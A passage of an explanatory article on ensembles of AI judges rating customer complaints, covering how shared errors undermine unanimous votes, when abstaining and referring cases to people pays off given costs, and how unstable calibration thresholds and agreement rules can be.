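| 3 of 5 | 100 | 5.8 | 100 | 11.0 |
| 4 of 5 | 74.4 | 0.7 | 91.2 | 10.1 |
| 5 of 5 | 32.8 | 0.03 | 59.9 | 10.0 |

With independent errors, abstaining on a quarter of the questions prevents almost nine in ten errors. With shared mistakes, requiring all five votes leaves 40 questions unanswered and prevents only one error. The remaining answers are also less reliable, because 10 of 60 are wrong instead of 11 of 100. In this example, a 4–1 vote is much safer than a unanimous one, because a dissenting vote rules out a mistake shared by all five. In practice, shared mistakes rarely affect every system, so the contrast would be less extreme.

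Measurements of recent models look more like the second case. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested how consistent the verdicts of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were when the material was changed in various ways. Of 23,170 observations, 2,014 were wrong. Abstaining whenever consistency was below 0.80, a common cut-off, would have prevented 801 of these errors and missed the other 1,213 (60%). Most of the missed errors had perfect or nearly perfect consistency, so a stricter cut-off would not have caught many more. According to the paper, combining different models does not detect these errors either, because the models tend to fail together.

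Abstention is also wasteful when the consistent comparison problem causes the split. If an apology and an escalation are both reasonable for a complaint rated about 7, the company pays for a person to review it but prevents no error and gets a decision no better than either of the two it had. Referral is worthwhile if the split might have another cause, such as an overlooked injury. The ratings can help identify the cause. Ratings of 6.9 and 7.1 suggest a close case, while ratings of 3 and 9 suggest that one system has misread the complaint.

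The right amount of abstention depends on the costs. If a referral costs *c*ᵣ and a wrong answer costs *c*ₑ, it makes sense to answer only when

$$\Pr(\text{the answer is wrong}) < \frac{c_r}{c_e}$$

If a person always gets referred cases right, a referral costs £5 and an error costs £50, the program should answer only when the chance of error is below 10%. In the example with shared mistakes, even a unanimous answer is wrong about 17% of the time, so it should go to a person unless there is other evidence for it.

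Estimating that chance from a small set of test questions can go badly wrong. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (2025) examined methods that use such a set to choose a cut-off for a model's confidence. Some cut-offs were 0.98, which made the model refuse nearly every question, and others were 0.01, which made it answer nearly all of them. Replacing the extreme values with 0.5 made the methods more consistent and is a sensible safeguard, but 0.5 doesn't reflect how serious a mistake would be.

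The share of cases referred can also change a lot with the definition of weak agreement. *Behind Aggregate Scores* classified 46.4% of its prompts as unresolved under its default rule, but between 33.6% and 54.4% under other reasonable settings. A company that expects to refer a third of its cases could end up referring more than half. Before choosing a rule, it should count how many past complaints each setting would have referred, and have people check a sample of the complaints the systems would have answered unanimously.
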